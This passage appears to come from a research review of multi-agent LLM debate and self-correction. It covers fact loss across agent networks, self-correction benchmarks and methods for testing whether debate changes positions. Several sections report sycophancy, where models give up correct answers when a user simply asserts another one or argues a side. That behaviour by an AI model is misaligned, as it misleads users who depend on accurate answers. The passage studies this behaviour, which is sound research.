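Wang and Yang designed the Grounded Debate Protocol to make agents engage with each other's reasoning. Each step must contain a claim and a "ground", a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim. For example, an agent might claim that a patient with a fasting glucose of 140 mg/dL has diabetes, on the ground that guidelines set the threshold at 126 mg/dL, measured on two occasions. In the debate round, each agent must also say whether it agrees with, disagrees with or extends a specific claim by a peer, and explain why.

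Under this protocol, similarity rose from 0.836 to 0.914. But an agent has to restate a claim to take a stance on it, so its text becomes more like its peer's even when it disagrees. Wang and Yang acknowledge that the replies necessarily share vocabulary. When they removed labels such as "CLAIM" from the text, about 90% of the protocol's advantage over standard debate remained. This rules out the labels as the main cause, but the text still contained the restated claims.

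The experts' points provide a better test, because the experts did not write in the protocol's format. Agents covered 88.2% of those points before a grounded debate and 85.6% after it, compared with 80.2% after a standard debate. The grounded protocol therefore reduced the loss of coverage but did not prevent it. The protocol's majority vote was also 2.4 percentage points less accurate than independent voting on both benchmarks, though neither difference was statistically significant.

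Grounded debate may be more useful for exposing disagreement than for removing it. Wang and Yang examined the 50 correct MedThink-Bench answers with the lowest CARA scores under each protocol. The agents relied on contradictory premises in 15 cases after grounded debate and in only one after standard debate. Requiring agents to name a specific fact may reveal contradictions that vague explanations hide.

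### Agents that know different things

In those experiments, every agent had the same information. If agents have different information, they may agree without discussing the facts that should have made them disagree.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 tasks to test this. In one, four agents must choose a place of safety. All of them know that West City has well-supplied hotels and lies across a bridge, that East Town offers shelter and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

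- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. The correct choice is North Hill, which people can still reach by a driveway. No agent can work this out alone, and none is told that the others have different information.

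Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time, while groups with the facts divided among them were right 30.1% of the time after discussion. The agents could use the hidden facts once an agent mentioned them, but often none did. People had the same difficulty on three of the tasks, where human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

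These tasks are harder than most group decisions. The researchers designed the shared facts to favour a wrong answer, and they kept a computer-generated task only if agents with divided facts scored 20% or less before discussion. Still, the design shows a weakness in comparing stated reasons. If all four agents chose West City because of its hotels, their choice would count as convergent agreement, even though each had a relevant fact that it never mentioned.

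### Do the facts survive the discussion?

Contested questions have no correct answer, so a group's answer can't show whether the group failed to combine its facts. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks the facts themselves. The study used 710 personal dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories, each paired with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5 split each background text into short facts, about 12 per dilemma and 16 per news story, and marked as critical those that could affect the answer.

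Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned answer, and wrote an opening post that had to mention all its facts and defend that answer. For three more rounds, it read other agents' posts and updated its view in a single paragraph. The researchers compared three networks:

- In the full network, every agent reads every other agent's post.
- In the tree, agents form a branching hierarchy, and each reads the agent above it and up to two below it.
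- In the chain, each agent reads only its immediate neighbours.

#### How much did the agents retain?

The retention measure is the Jaccard similarity used earlier for word overlap, applied here to sets of facts. If $B_i$ is the set of facts that agent $i$ received, and $\hat{B}_i$ is the set that GPT-5 finds in its latest post, then

$$R_{\text{system}}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_i B_i\cap\bigcup_i\hat{B}_i\right|}{\left|\bigcup_i B_i\cup\bigcup_i\hat{B}_i\right|},\qquad R_{\text{agent}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|B_i\cap\hat{B}_i|}{|B_i\cup\hat{B}_i|}.$$

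The agents start with all the facts between them, so $R_{\text{system}}$ is simply the share of facts that at least one agent still mentions.

$R_{\text{agent}}$ is harder to interpret because it falls when an agent mentions a fact it has learned. In one discussion, an agent started with facts 1, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10, and its next post mentioned facts 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. It kept four of its six original facts, or 67%, but the new fact 8 raised the denominator from six to seven and lowered the score to 57%. An agent that mentioned every fact in a typical news story would score only about 32%, because it started with about a third of them.

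The system measure is therefore more informative. The table shows the percentage of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned after three rounds. Before the discussion, the figure was close to 100% for every model.

| Model and network | Dilemmas | News |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, full | 46.5 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1, tree | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1, chain | 36.0 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3, full | 76.7 | 64.8 |
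| Gemini 3, tree | 77.4 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3, chain | 77.5 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 3.5, full | 78.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 3.5, tree | 77.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 3.5, chain | 78.1 | 70.9 |

The paper's largest loss, 72%, was for GPT-4.1 on news stories. Qwen and Gemini lost between 22% and 38%. The choice of model affected the loss much more than the shape of the network did, perhaps because GPT-4.1 writes more concisely. When Wan and colleagues asked each model to describe some news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 averaged 87 words, Qwen 133 and Gemini 146.

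Agents lost many more critical facts when they read other agents' posts. On news stories, the share of critical facts that GPT-4.1 kept fell by 19.2 percentage points when each agent revised its post alone for three rounds, and by 67.8 points in the full network. Limited space may explain some of this difference, because an agent that responds to several others in one paragraph has less room for its own facts. A control with unrelated posts, like the one Bertalanič and Fortuna used, would help test this.

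The count is also strict, because GPT-5 had instructions not to count a fact that a post only partly supported. A detail that an agent merged into a broader statement could therefore be counted as lost. The facts that remained were more general, on average, than those that were lost.

#### Why did the stances converge?

The agents' stances also moved closer together, with stance entropy falling in every round. But the experimenters had created the initial disagreement by assigning answers to the agents, and the later prompts did not repeat the assignment. Some agents may simply have stopped defending the answers they were assigned.

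If agents agree for the same reasons, we would expect them to drift towards the answer the model gives when it has no assigned position. Wan and colleagues asked each model the same questions directly and compared its answers with the majority stance of its group after discussion. The two matched in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the network and the type of question. The researchers conclude that the final stances are anchored in the model's "prior" view.

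This evidence is suggestive at best. Two unrelated sets of yes-or-no answers would match half the time if either were evenly split, and more often if both leaned the same way. The model also had the full background text when it answered directly, so a match could mean that the group reached the conclusion the full evidence supports. A stronger test would assign every agent the opposite of the model's direct answer and count how many groups return to the direct answer.

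The convergence doesn't seem to depend closely on the loss of facts. When agents were instructed to be stubborn, their stances stayed much further apart, but the agents retained about as many facts as they did without that instruction.

### Is an unstated fact lost?

In this experiment, an agent that leaves a fact out of its post usually loses access to it, because later prompts include the agent's previous post but not its original list of facts. It can use the fact again only if a peer mentions it. But in Wang and Yang's debates, each agent's first response stays in its prompt, so an agent could leave a point out of its second response and still take it into account.

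A fact can also influence a conclusion without appearing in the final post. The agent that started with six facts was discussing someone who planned to go on holiday alone if their boyfriend didn't renew his passport in time. Its assigned view was that the plan was wrong. By the last round it no longer mentioned that the passport had expired in May 2018, and its retention score was 29%. But it still mentioned the "numerous reminders" the boyfriend had received and accepted that these justified stepping back, though it would have preferred one last warning.

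Wan and colleagues describe this as a reversal of stance, probably because the agent was persuaded after it had lost facts. The agent wrote that it was "more in the middle now", which a yes-or-no label can't record. Its final argument depended on the reminders and on who was responsible for the passport, so the expiry date would probably have made no difference.

Other omissions may matter more. GPT-5 judged that the facts still mentioned after three rounds would give a significantly misleading picture in 64.5% of dilemmas and 58.4% of news stories. An experimenter could test whether such omissions affect the agents' conclusions by giving each agent its original facts again after the last round and asking for a new answer. A control group would answer again without the facts. If the agents given the facts changed their answers more often than the control group, the omissions must have influenced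 some conclusions.

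## Does criticism change a model's conclusion or only its text?

An agent in a debate reads several messages at once, so it is hard to tell which of them it responded to. Studies in which one model revises its answer after criticism from a single source are easier to interpret.

Suppose a model says that a 9-tonne lorry can cross a bridge with a 12-tonne limit, and a critic points out that the lorry is also carrying a 2-tonne load. The model could respond in three ways:

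- It could change its conclusion and say that the lorry can't cross, which would be wrong, because the total is only 11 tonnes.
- It could keep its conclusion and repair its reasons by adding the load.
- It could ignore the load and reword its old answer, for example by saying that the lorry is "comfortably within the limit".

The best response here is to repair the reasons, but both this and mere rewording leave the model's answer unchanged. Most of the studies below recorded only answers, so they are better at detecting new conclusions than repaired reasons.

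### Can a model correct itself?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested self-correction, in which a model answers a question, looks for problems in its answer and then answers again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
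| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 scored 89.7% on the common-sense questions after up to two reviews. Random guessing would have scored almost as high. Each question has five options, so a model that tried two of the other four at random after a wrong answer would fix half of its mistakes and score 87.9%.

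More recent models lose less accuracy when they review their answers, but they still gain little. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave the same two-step task to people and to five models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On multiple-choice maths questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.3%, while people's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%. On questions about the timing of events, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 53.6% to 52.0%. When predicting a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review, all five models became less accurate and people became more accurate.

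Tao and colleagues also compared revising an answer with answering afresh, a comparison similar in purpose to the no-peer control in debate. On the maths questions, revising was not significantly better for any of the models. The researchers express the gain from a revision in bits,

$$\Delta I=\log_2\frac{p_2}{p_1},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of ten runs that gave the correct answer before and after it. A rise from 50% to 60% is therefore a gain of 0.26 bits. They acknowledge that this restates accuracy on another scale.

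They conclude that a model can't reduce its uncertainty without outside information. But the people in the study improved without outside information. Someone who checks a sum may find a mistake without learning any new facts. The results show that these models' reviews rarely helped, but they don't rule out that a review without feedback can help.

#### Do reasoning models do better?

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer and may correct mistakes along the way. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that a later request to revise then tests only whether further checking helps.

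In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues planted errors in models' reasoning and found that the models, even those without special training in long reasoning, often corrected them within the same response. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests for a "blind spot", where a model misses an error in its own text that it would correct in someone else's. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and adding the word "Wait" nearly removed it in the others.

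Asking a model to reconsider its choice doesn't reliably make it more accurate. In *Sci∏vot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models to choose between an AI agent's research plan and a senior researcher's correction of it. When the models reconsidered, their overall accuracy did not consistently improve, and they sometimes abandoned a correct choice and returned to the original mistake. The researchers had selected cases on which models' choices varied, so these reversals may be less common on ordinary questions.

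*MatSciBench* (2025) tested self-correction on materials-science problems with five models that did not use extended reasoning. Self-correction improved 233 answers and worsened 342, but average accuracy fell by only 2.1%. Some of the improvements came from finding real mistakes, such as a wrong formula (28.6%) or a calculation error (25.1%).

### Does it matter who makes the counterargument?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with its user. To measure it, Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, presented the same counterargument in two ways:

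1. Eight models answered 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice tests, covering common sense, logic, medicine and a range of academic subjects.
2. The researchers paired a model's answer with a different answer from another model, including its reasoning. The original answer was right in about half of the pairs. When it was wrong, the other model's answer was right.
3. In the rebuttal condition, the other model's reasoning arrived as the user's next message. In the judging condition, a new prompt showed both answers side by side and asked which was correct.

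The table shows how often each model chose the counterargument, first for all pairs and then for only the pairs where its original answer was correct.

| Model | All pairs: rebuttal | All pairs: judging | Original correct: rebuttal | Original correct: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
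| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% | 35.5% |

Models conceded 56.1% of the time on average when the counterargument was a rebuttal and 43.6% when they judged it side by side with their own answer. Over all pairs, the difference was statistically significant for six models, but GPT-4o mini conceded less often to a rebuttal.

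Correct counterarguments also succeeded more often than wrong ones. The rates were 66.4% and 45.2% when they were presented as rebuttals, and about 56% and 31% in the judging condition. Correctness made a difference of 21 to 25 percentage points, while presentation made a difference of 11 to 14. Some of the effect of correctness may come from the models' confidence, since a model may hold its wrong answers less firmly than its right ones.

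The comparison is flawed because the two prompts also required different kinds of output. Under the judging prompt, the model had to analyse both lines of reasoning before choosing, while under the rebuttal prompt it had to reply with only a letter. Models may have judged more accurately because they could reason before answering, not because the challenge no longer came from a user. The judging prompt also didn't identify either answer as the model's own.

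#### The same answer in different words

Kim and Khashabi also tested rebuttals that gave an answer without reasons. When the prompt presented the answer as material to "assess", models adopted it 24.1% of the time. When the user wrote "The answer should be C", they adopted it 84.5% of the time and gave up 75.7% of their correct answers. Neither message contained an argument, so argument quality can't explain the gap. The models may instead have treated the user's sentence as a correction from someone who knew the answer, or even as an instruction.

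The content of an argument still had some influence. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the reasoning in 319 pairs of original arguments and rebuttals on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.89 points higher than the original when the model conceded, and 2.58 points lower when it did not.

Kim and Khashabi recommend judging answers side by side as the best way to correct a model, and they report a net accuracy gain of 24.6%. That figure is how often models conceded when their original answer was wrong, minus how often they conceded when it was right. Each case made up about half of the pairs, so accuracy rose by only about 12 points. Kim and Khashabi also observed that models seldom apologized when they conceded, and instead altered or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit the user's answer. A model's explanation after a concession is therefore poor evidence of why it conceded.

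### How much correct feedback do models use?

Feedback from someone who knows the answer tests whether a model can use that feedback. As *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out, improvement after outside feedback doesn't show that the model can find its own mistakes.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, come closest to measuring whether a revision repairs the reasoning in an answer. They took answers from a strong model and planted one error in each, for example by reversing cause and effect in "high inflation forced the central bank to raise interest rates". A second model then revised the answer, with or without feedback about the error, and a judge checked whether the error was gone. The table shows the percentage of errors that each model fixed.

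| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| There is a problem | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What the problem is | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Gemini fixed most of the errors without any criticism, so the most detailed feedback added only 9.3 percentage points. A researcher who didn't measure that baseline might credit the critic with nearly all of the repairs. The smaller model gained much more from feedback, but it still didn't fix about a fifth of the errors after being told how.

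Feedback also led to more content changes and fewer style changes, but a general judgment of quality could miss the difference. In 205 cases, Gemini removed the error only when it had feedback. When a stronger Gemini model compared the two revisions, it preferred the one without the error only 54.6% of the time, and otherwise declared a tie or chose the faulty version. A study of revision therefore needs to check whether the specific error is gone, not just which text seems better.

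#### What remains wrong after ten attempts?

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can improve with correct feedback. A solver model answered a question, and if its answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini wrote specific feedback using the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. A filter hid the final answer from the solver. The solver could then try again up to ten times, with access to all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

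Performance improved quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, and 96.5% on graduate-level science questions. The researchers estimated the score each model would reach if it used all the feedback successfully. After ten rounds, even the best models were 15% to 25% below that score on the competition and 3% to 8% below it on the science questions.

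Some of the remaining errors came from repeating rejected answers. When told only that its answer was wrong, Maverick scored 85.9% on the science questions. Each question has four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would have solved them all by its fourth attempt. Generating 25 answers per round and discarding those already rejected improved accuracy, but not to the estimated maximum.

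OpenAI's o4-mini classified the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds, with and without extended thinking. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to "feedback resistance", depending on the test and the model, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Some of these percentages probably come from very few questions. For example, one pair is 85.7% and 14.3%, which would result from splitting seven questions six to one.

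The "resistance" category covers any failure to use clear feedback, so it includes more than stubbornness. A model could accept that a step was wrong, fix it and then make a new mistake. This may explain much of the failure on an unfamiliar form of multiplication, where no model scored above 20%. The models' confidence in their first answers didn't predict which errors would persist. To distinguish stubbornness from new mistakes, someone would have to check whether each new attempt fixed the step that the feedback had identified.

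### Which positions survive a change of user?

Contested questions have no answer key, so we need another way to tell a model's own position from an echo of the user's. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) provides a test called llm-bias-bench. It puts the same claim to a model in three separate conversations, with a user who is undecided, one who supports the claim and one who opposes it. Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user for five turns, and another model then judges the tested model's final position.

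| With an undecided user | With a supporter | With an opponent | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | agrees | The model has a position of its own. |
| any verdict | agrees | disagrees | The model follows the user. |
| any verdict | disagrees | agrees | The model opposes the user. |

A model also counts as leaning towards a position if it takes the same side in two conversations and is neutral or refuses to answer in the third. A single conversation with a supporter would not distinguish the first two rows.

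The study tested 13 models on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. In the "direct" version, the user asks for the model's opinion and presses for an answer. In the "indirect" version, the user never asks for an opinion. Users who support or oppose a position argue their side, and undecided users explore both. For six of the models, the table shows the percentage of topics on which each held a position, leaned towards one, or followed the user.

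| Model | Position, direct | Position, indirect | Followed user, direct | Followed user, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 23.7 | 36.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0 | 60.5 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 55.3 | 60.5 | 31.6 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.5 | 21.1 | 55.3 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.6 | 10.5 | 21.1 | 86.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.1 | 2.6 | 34.2 | 94.7 |

Across all 13 models, the median share of topics on which a model followed the user rose from 50.0% to 78.9% in the indirect version. That is a factor of about 1.6, less than the two to three times that Nogueira and colleagues describe.

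The indirect results may also reflect the models' replies more than their conclusions. The judge looks at whether the model conceded the user's arguments, resisted them or stayed balanced, but nobody asks the model for its own answer. A model that politely grants every argument could count as having adopted the user's position even if its own answer hasn't changed. Asking for that answer in a separate call after the conversation would test this.

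The verdicts also vary by chance. When the researchers ran 148 conversations twice with the same settings, the two verdicts matched only 79.1% of the time. They advise assuming an error margin of about 20% for the result on any single topic.

#### Do better arguments change more positions?

In another experiment, Nogueira and colleagues selected 200 cases in which a model had taken a side when talking to an undecided user, then had a simulated user argue the opposite side. The model ended on the user's side in 71.0% of cases when Claude Opus 4.6 played the user and 58.6% when the smaller Sabiazinho-4 did. When the model had started out neutral, the figures were 83.6% and 77.3%.

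The stronger arguer therefore had a bigger advantage when it had a position to overcome, which suggests that argument quality mattered. But even the weaker arguer usually succeeded, so persistence or the user's role may have mattered more. Some of the 200 positions may also have been verdicts that the model reached by chance and would not have repeated.

### What carries over to debate?

These models changed sides far more often than the agents in Qian's debates, where only 7.7% of recipients switched options when a peer was told to oppose them. A user's authority is one possible reason. Developers train assistants to be helpful to users, and a user who objects may know something the model doesn't. But Nogueira's users also argued for one side for five turns, and the judge inferred the model's position from its replies, whereas Qian's agents had to choose an option on every turn and could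 see their earlier choice. No study here varies only the speaker's authority.

In a standard debate, peers' messages usually arrive in the user turn, so they differ from a user's messages only in label and wording. Kim and Khashabi's full rebuttal is close to a debate message because it consists of another model's reasoning and a neutral request to assess it. Its 56.1% concession rate is therefore more relevant to debate than the 84.5% rate for a user's flat correction, though both come from questions selected because models disagreed on them.

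The results on correct feedback carry over less well to debate. In *Feedback Friction*, the critic had the answer key and the solver never had to revisit a correct answer, so feedback could not lower its score. In debate, a peer may be wrong, and an agent that trusts it can lose a correct answer. A peer can also state its answer outright, which the filter prevented the critic from doing. Copying that answer may be easier for an agent than repairing its own reasoning, and the only way to tell which it did is to check whether it fixed the faulty step.

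## How should a debate system be tested for real differences of position?

A test needs at least two sets of runs on the same questions, one with debate and one control in which agents have no peers. The experimenter records each agent's conclusion in both sets and, in the debate runs, keeps it separate from what the agent tells its peers.

### The procedure

1. Write the questions and answer options in advance, with "undecided" as one of the options. Word some questions both ways, such as "The tax should be raised" and "The tax should not be raised", to catch agents that agree with any statement.
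2. Ask each agent privately for its option and main reasons before it sees any message from a peer.
3. Run the debate, and store the replies separately from the options and reasons.
4. After each turn, copy the agent's conversation, ask the copy for its current option and reasons, then discard the copy. The agent in the debate never sees this question or its answer.
5. Run a no-peer control from the same first answers, with the same wording and number of turns. Add a run that shows only the peers' answers, as Hao and colleagues did, to help separate conformity from persuasion.
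6. Have a blind judge compare position texts from all the runs in random order and say whether the conclusion, the reasons or only the wording differs. Have people rate a sample of the same pairs.
7. Repeat whole debates, including the first answers.
8. Save every prompt, reply and individual answer.

Step 4 requires extra calls, but it avoids a weakness in Qian's method, which asks for everything in a single pass. An agent that has just written a reply may choose an option to match it.

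*To Manipulate or Not* (2026) is a useful example for step 7. It ran ten independent debates for each of 48 combinations of models, assigned positions, persuasion styles and wordings. The two wordings took opposite sides of the same issue.

Step 8 matters because missing records can make a result impossible to check. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) reanalysed archived debates and found that, in one set, the text of the majority answer changed 90.8% of the time. Some of those changes may only have been in wording, but the archives don't include each agent's answer, so nobody can rescore them. The checklist in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) also includes random seeds, rules for retrying failed calls, parsing rules and speaking orders.

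### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, three agents answer 100 questions. Each agent then writes one reply to its peers on each question and answers again, which gives 300 replies and 300 agent-question pairs. As a control, the same agents also answer again without peers.

| Measurement | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with challenge language | 180 of 300 | 60% |
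| Questions on which the first options differ | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Questions on which the final options differ | 8 of 100 | 8% |
| Pairs that flip after debate | 45 of 300 | 15% |
| Pairs that flip in the control | 30 of 300 | 10% |
| Excess flips after debate | 15 of 300 | 5 points |

At least 120 of the 180 challenging replies come from agents whose peers chose the same option, because the agents write only 60 replies on the 20 disputed questions. Those agents may still object to each other's reasons, and the blind judge's comparison would show whether they do.

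Disagreement falls from 20 questions to 8, but this doesn't show that debate caused the fall. If agents in the control also choose different final options on only 8 questions, answering again without debate is enough to explain the fall.

#### Why the excess is not the number of agents persuaded

The 15 excess flips are the 45 pairs that flip after debate minus the 30 that flip in the control. The number of pairs that flip only after debate can be anything from 15, if all 30 control pairs also flip after debate, to 45, if none of them do. Some of those flips may be due to chance.

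Peers can also change which answers agents flip to without causing many more flips. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), 96.3% of flips after one round of debate went towards the majority of the agent's peers. But most of the flipping also occurred when agents reconsidered without peers, so the peers mainly influenced which answer the agents switched to. In the invented example, suppose that 25 of the 45 flips after debate end on an option that a peer first chose, compared with 5 of the 30 in the control. Debate then adds 20 flips to peers' options, but only 15 flips in total.

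Even when peers cause a flip, the agent may be conforming. The count also excludes agents that changed their reasons but kept the same option. If all 300 pairs were independent and the two runs unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the excess would run from −0.3 to 10.3 points, so there may be no excess.

Running both conditions many times from the same first answer would help identify which agents the debate affected. An agent that changes its answer in nine of ten debates and one of ten controls has probably responded to its peers, whereas one that changes its answer in half of the runs in each condition is unstable.

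### What each pattern shows

| Pattern | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Heavy challenge, with the same options and reasons from the start | The agents objected without holding different positions. |
| Heavy challenge, with the same options but different reasons | The agents held different positions, but only in their reasons. |
| Heavy challenge and different options, with flips as frequent as in the control and in similar directions | The agents disagreed, but there is no sign that their messages changed anyone's option. |
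| Little challenge and different first options, with more moves to peers' options than in the control | Peers changed some answers. The answers-only run helps to show whether reasons mattered. |
| Little challenge and the same options throughout, with reasons changing more than in the control | The messages changed some agents' reasons. |
| Options converge equally in debate and in the control | Answering again is enough to explain the convergence. |
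| Public answers converge, but private answers do not | Some agents changed their statements to peers without changing their private answers. |

The fourth and fifth patterns are easy to miss in a transcript. If every agent ends by writing "I agree", only the earlier private records show whether they agreed all along or some changed their positions.

In the invented example, most of the challenges came from agents that had chosen the same option as their peers, and the small excess of flips is weak evidence that debate changed the number of flips.

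### Sources of error

#### Asking can fix or disturb an answer

Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same science questions in separate, identical calls, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers to a question disagreed. When the "answer again" prompt showed GPT-4o an earlier answer, it changed only 8.8% of its answers. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they are consistent with the other evidence that models tend to repeat an answer attributed to them.

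*Who Convinced Whom?* tested the effect of labels more directly by swapping them between an agent's previous response and a peer's, leaving the text of both unchanged. Labelling a response as the agent's own multiplied the odds in favour of that response's answer by about two to four, depending on the model. Moving the response to another place in the prompt had almost no effect. The control should therefore show each agent the same earlier answers, with the same labels, as the debate.

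The timing of the question also matters. In another experiment, the researchers interrupted agents after they had read their peers' messages but before they had written any reasoning, and made them choose an option. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answer, 65.4% already chose the new answer when interrupted, compared with 22.3% in a no-peer control. An agent may therefore choose a new answer before it writes its reasons for the change.

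This gap may arise partly because the new answer in a debate is often in a peer's message, where an interrupted agent can copy it, whereas in the control the agent usually has to produce it itself. The early choice was also easy to disturb. Inserting reasoning about an unrelated question before asking for the option shrank the gap from 43.0 points to 4.6.

#### Missing answers can create an effect

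A program that reads agents' answers will sometimes fail to read one. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, this happened most often in the first round, so counting those answers as wrong would have lowered the first vote's score and made debate look more helpful. The paper therefore compared only questions on which the program could read every answer, but the excluded questions may have differed from the rest.

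Suppose the program in the invented example could not read 12 of the answers after debate and counted them as unchanged. The true number of flips would be between 45 and 57, and the excess would be between 5 and 9 points. Reporting both limits is safer than dropping the 12 pairs. Dropping "undecided" answers causes a similar problem, because an agent that moves from "yes" to "undecided" has changed its position.

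Tests that assign sides need to account for agents that don't follow their instructions. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026) instructed some agents to stick to a wrong answer. GPT-OSS did so through all five rounds in 99.75% of cases, but Gemma in only 68.54%. Excluding the cases where agents disobeyed could bias the comparison, because they may have disobeyed on particular kinds of questions. The study's main comparison therefore keeps every case and groups it by the instruction the agent received, whether or not the agent followed it.

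#### Answers to the same question are not independent

Three agents answering one question often succeed or fail together, especially if they run on the same model. *Who Convinced Whom?* expresses this as the number of independent voters that three agents are worth,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{3}{1+2\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their results on the same question. With a correlation of 0.5, three agents are worth 1.5 independent ones. In the invented example, the same correlation between flips would widen the margin of error on the excess from 5.3 to 7.5 points. The test would then need about 450 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true excess of 5 points.

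Debate makes the agents less independent. On questions where they initially disagreed, three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of working alone.

The usual remedy is to resample whole questions. A program draws 100 questions at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all three agents' answers to each one from both the debate and the control. It then recalculates the excess. The program does this many times (2,000 in *Who Convinced Whom?*), and the middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval.

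Resampling one set of runs doesn't show how much the results would change if the agents ran again. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's self-correction condition, Ministral scored 44%, 55% and 46% in three runs on the same maths benchmark, so a single run could have been off by several points.

### Designs that make positions easier to audit

#### Keeping the stance outside the model

The system in *Belief Engine* stores an agent's stance as a number outside the language model, so that anyone can trace which arguments moved it. It works as follows:

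1. A language model extracts the separate claims from each message and labels each one as for or against the proposition.
2. A scorer gives each claim a strength from 0 to 1, and the system sets aside the weaker of two near-identical claims.
3. A fixed formula calculates the stance $S$, from −1 (opposed) to +1 (in favour).
4. The agent's language model writes a reply that expresses this stance.

In the basic version, the formula is

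$$L=\sum_i p_i\ln(1+s_i\gamma_i),\qquad S=\frac{2}{1+e^{-L}}-1,$$

where $p_i$ is +1 for a supporting claim and −1 for an opposing one, and $s_i$ is the claim's strength. The weight $\gamma_i$ is the "anchoring" setting for the agent's starting arguments and the "uptake" setting for later ones.

For example, suppose an agent starts with one supporting argument of strength 0.8 and an anchoring of 1, which gives a stance of 0.29. It then reads two opposing arguments of the same strength. If its uptake is 0.4, its stance falls to 0.02. If its uptake is 1, its stance falls to −0.29 and it changes sides.

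The best evidence for the system shows that its replies express the stance it calculates. Across ten propositions, a language model judge that saw only the proposition and the reply gave scores that correlated at 0.96 with the assigned stance. The researchers have not tested whether human readers would agree with the judge.

Other parts of the system have weaker support. The extractor found a claim in 97 of 100 short texts, and the strongest claim pointed in the right direction in 94 of those 97. But each text contained a single clean argument, while debate replies often mix objections with concessions. Strength scores from a language model barely correlated with human ratings of argument quality (a correlation of 0.09). A trained classifier did much better (0.72), though it was tested on the same kind of data it was trained on.

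The researchers also tested whether the formula could reproduce opinion changes among 2,495 people from the DEBATE discussions. Its typical error was 0.466, only slightly lower than the 0.489 from assuming that nobody changed. For people who moved in the direction of the arguments they received, the error fell from 0.718 to 0.395, but the researchers could identify this group only after seeing everyone's final opinion.

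As the paper notes, none of these tests shows how an ordinary language model changes its position, because the formula sets the stance and the model only expresses it. But texts with a known stance are useful for testing a blind judge before it rates real debates.

The work also supports recording positions after every turn. For each person, the researchers compared two combinations of anchoring and uptake. In 869 of 2,441 cases, the two combinations led to the same final stance, even though the stances had differed by at least 0.20 along the way.

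#### Measuring the process

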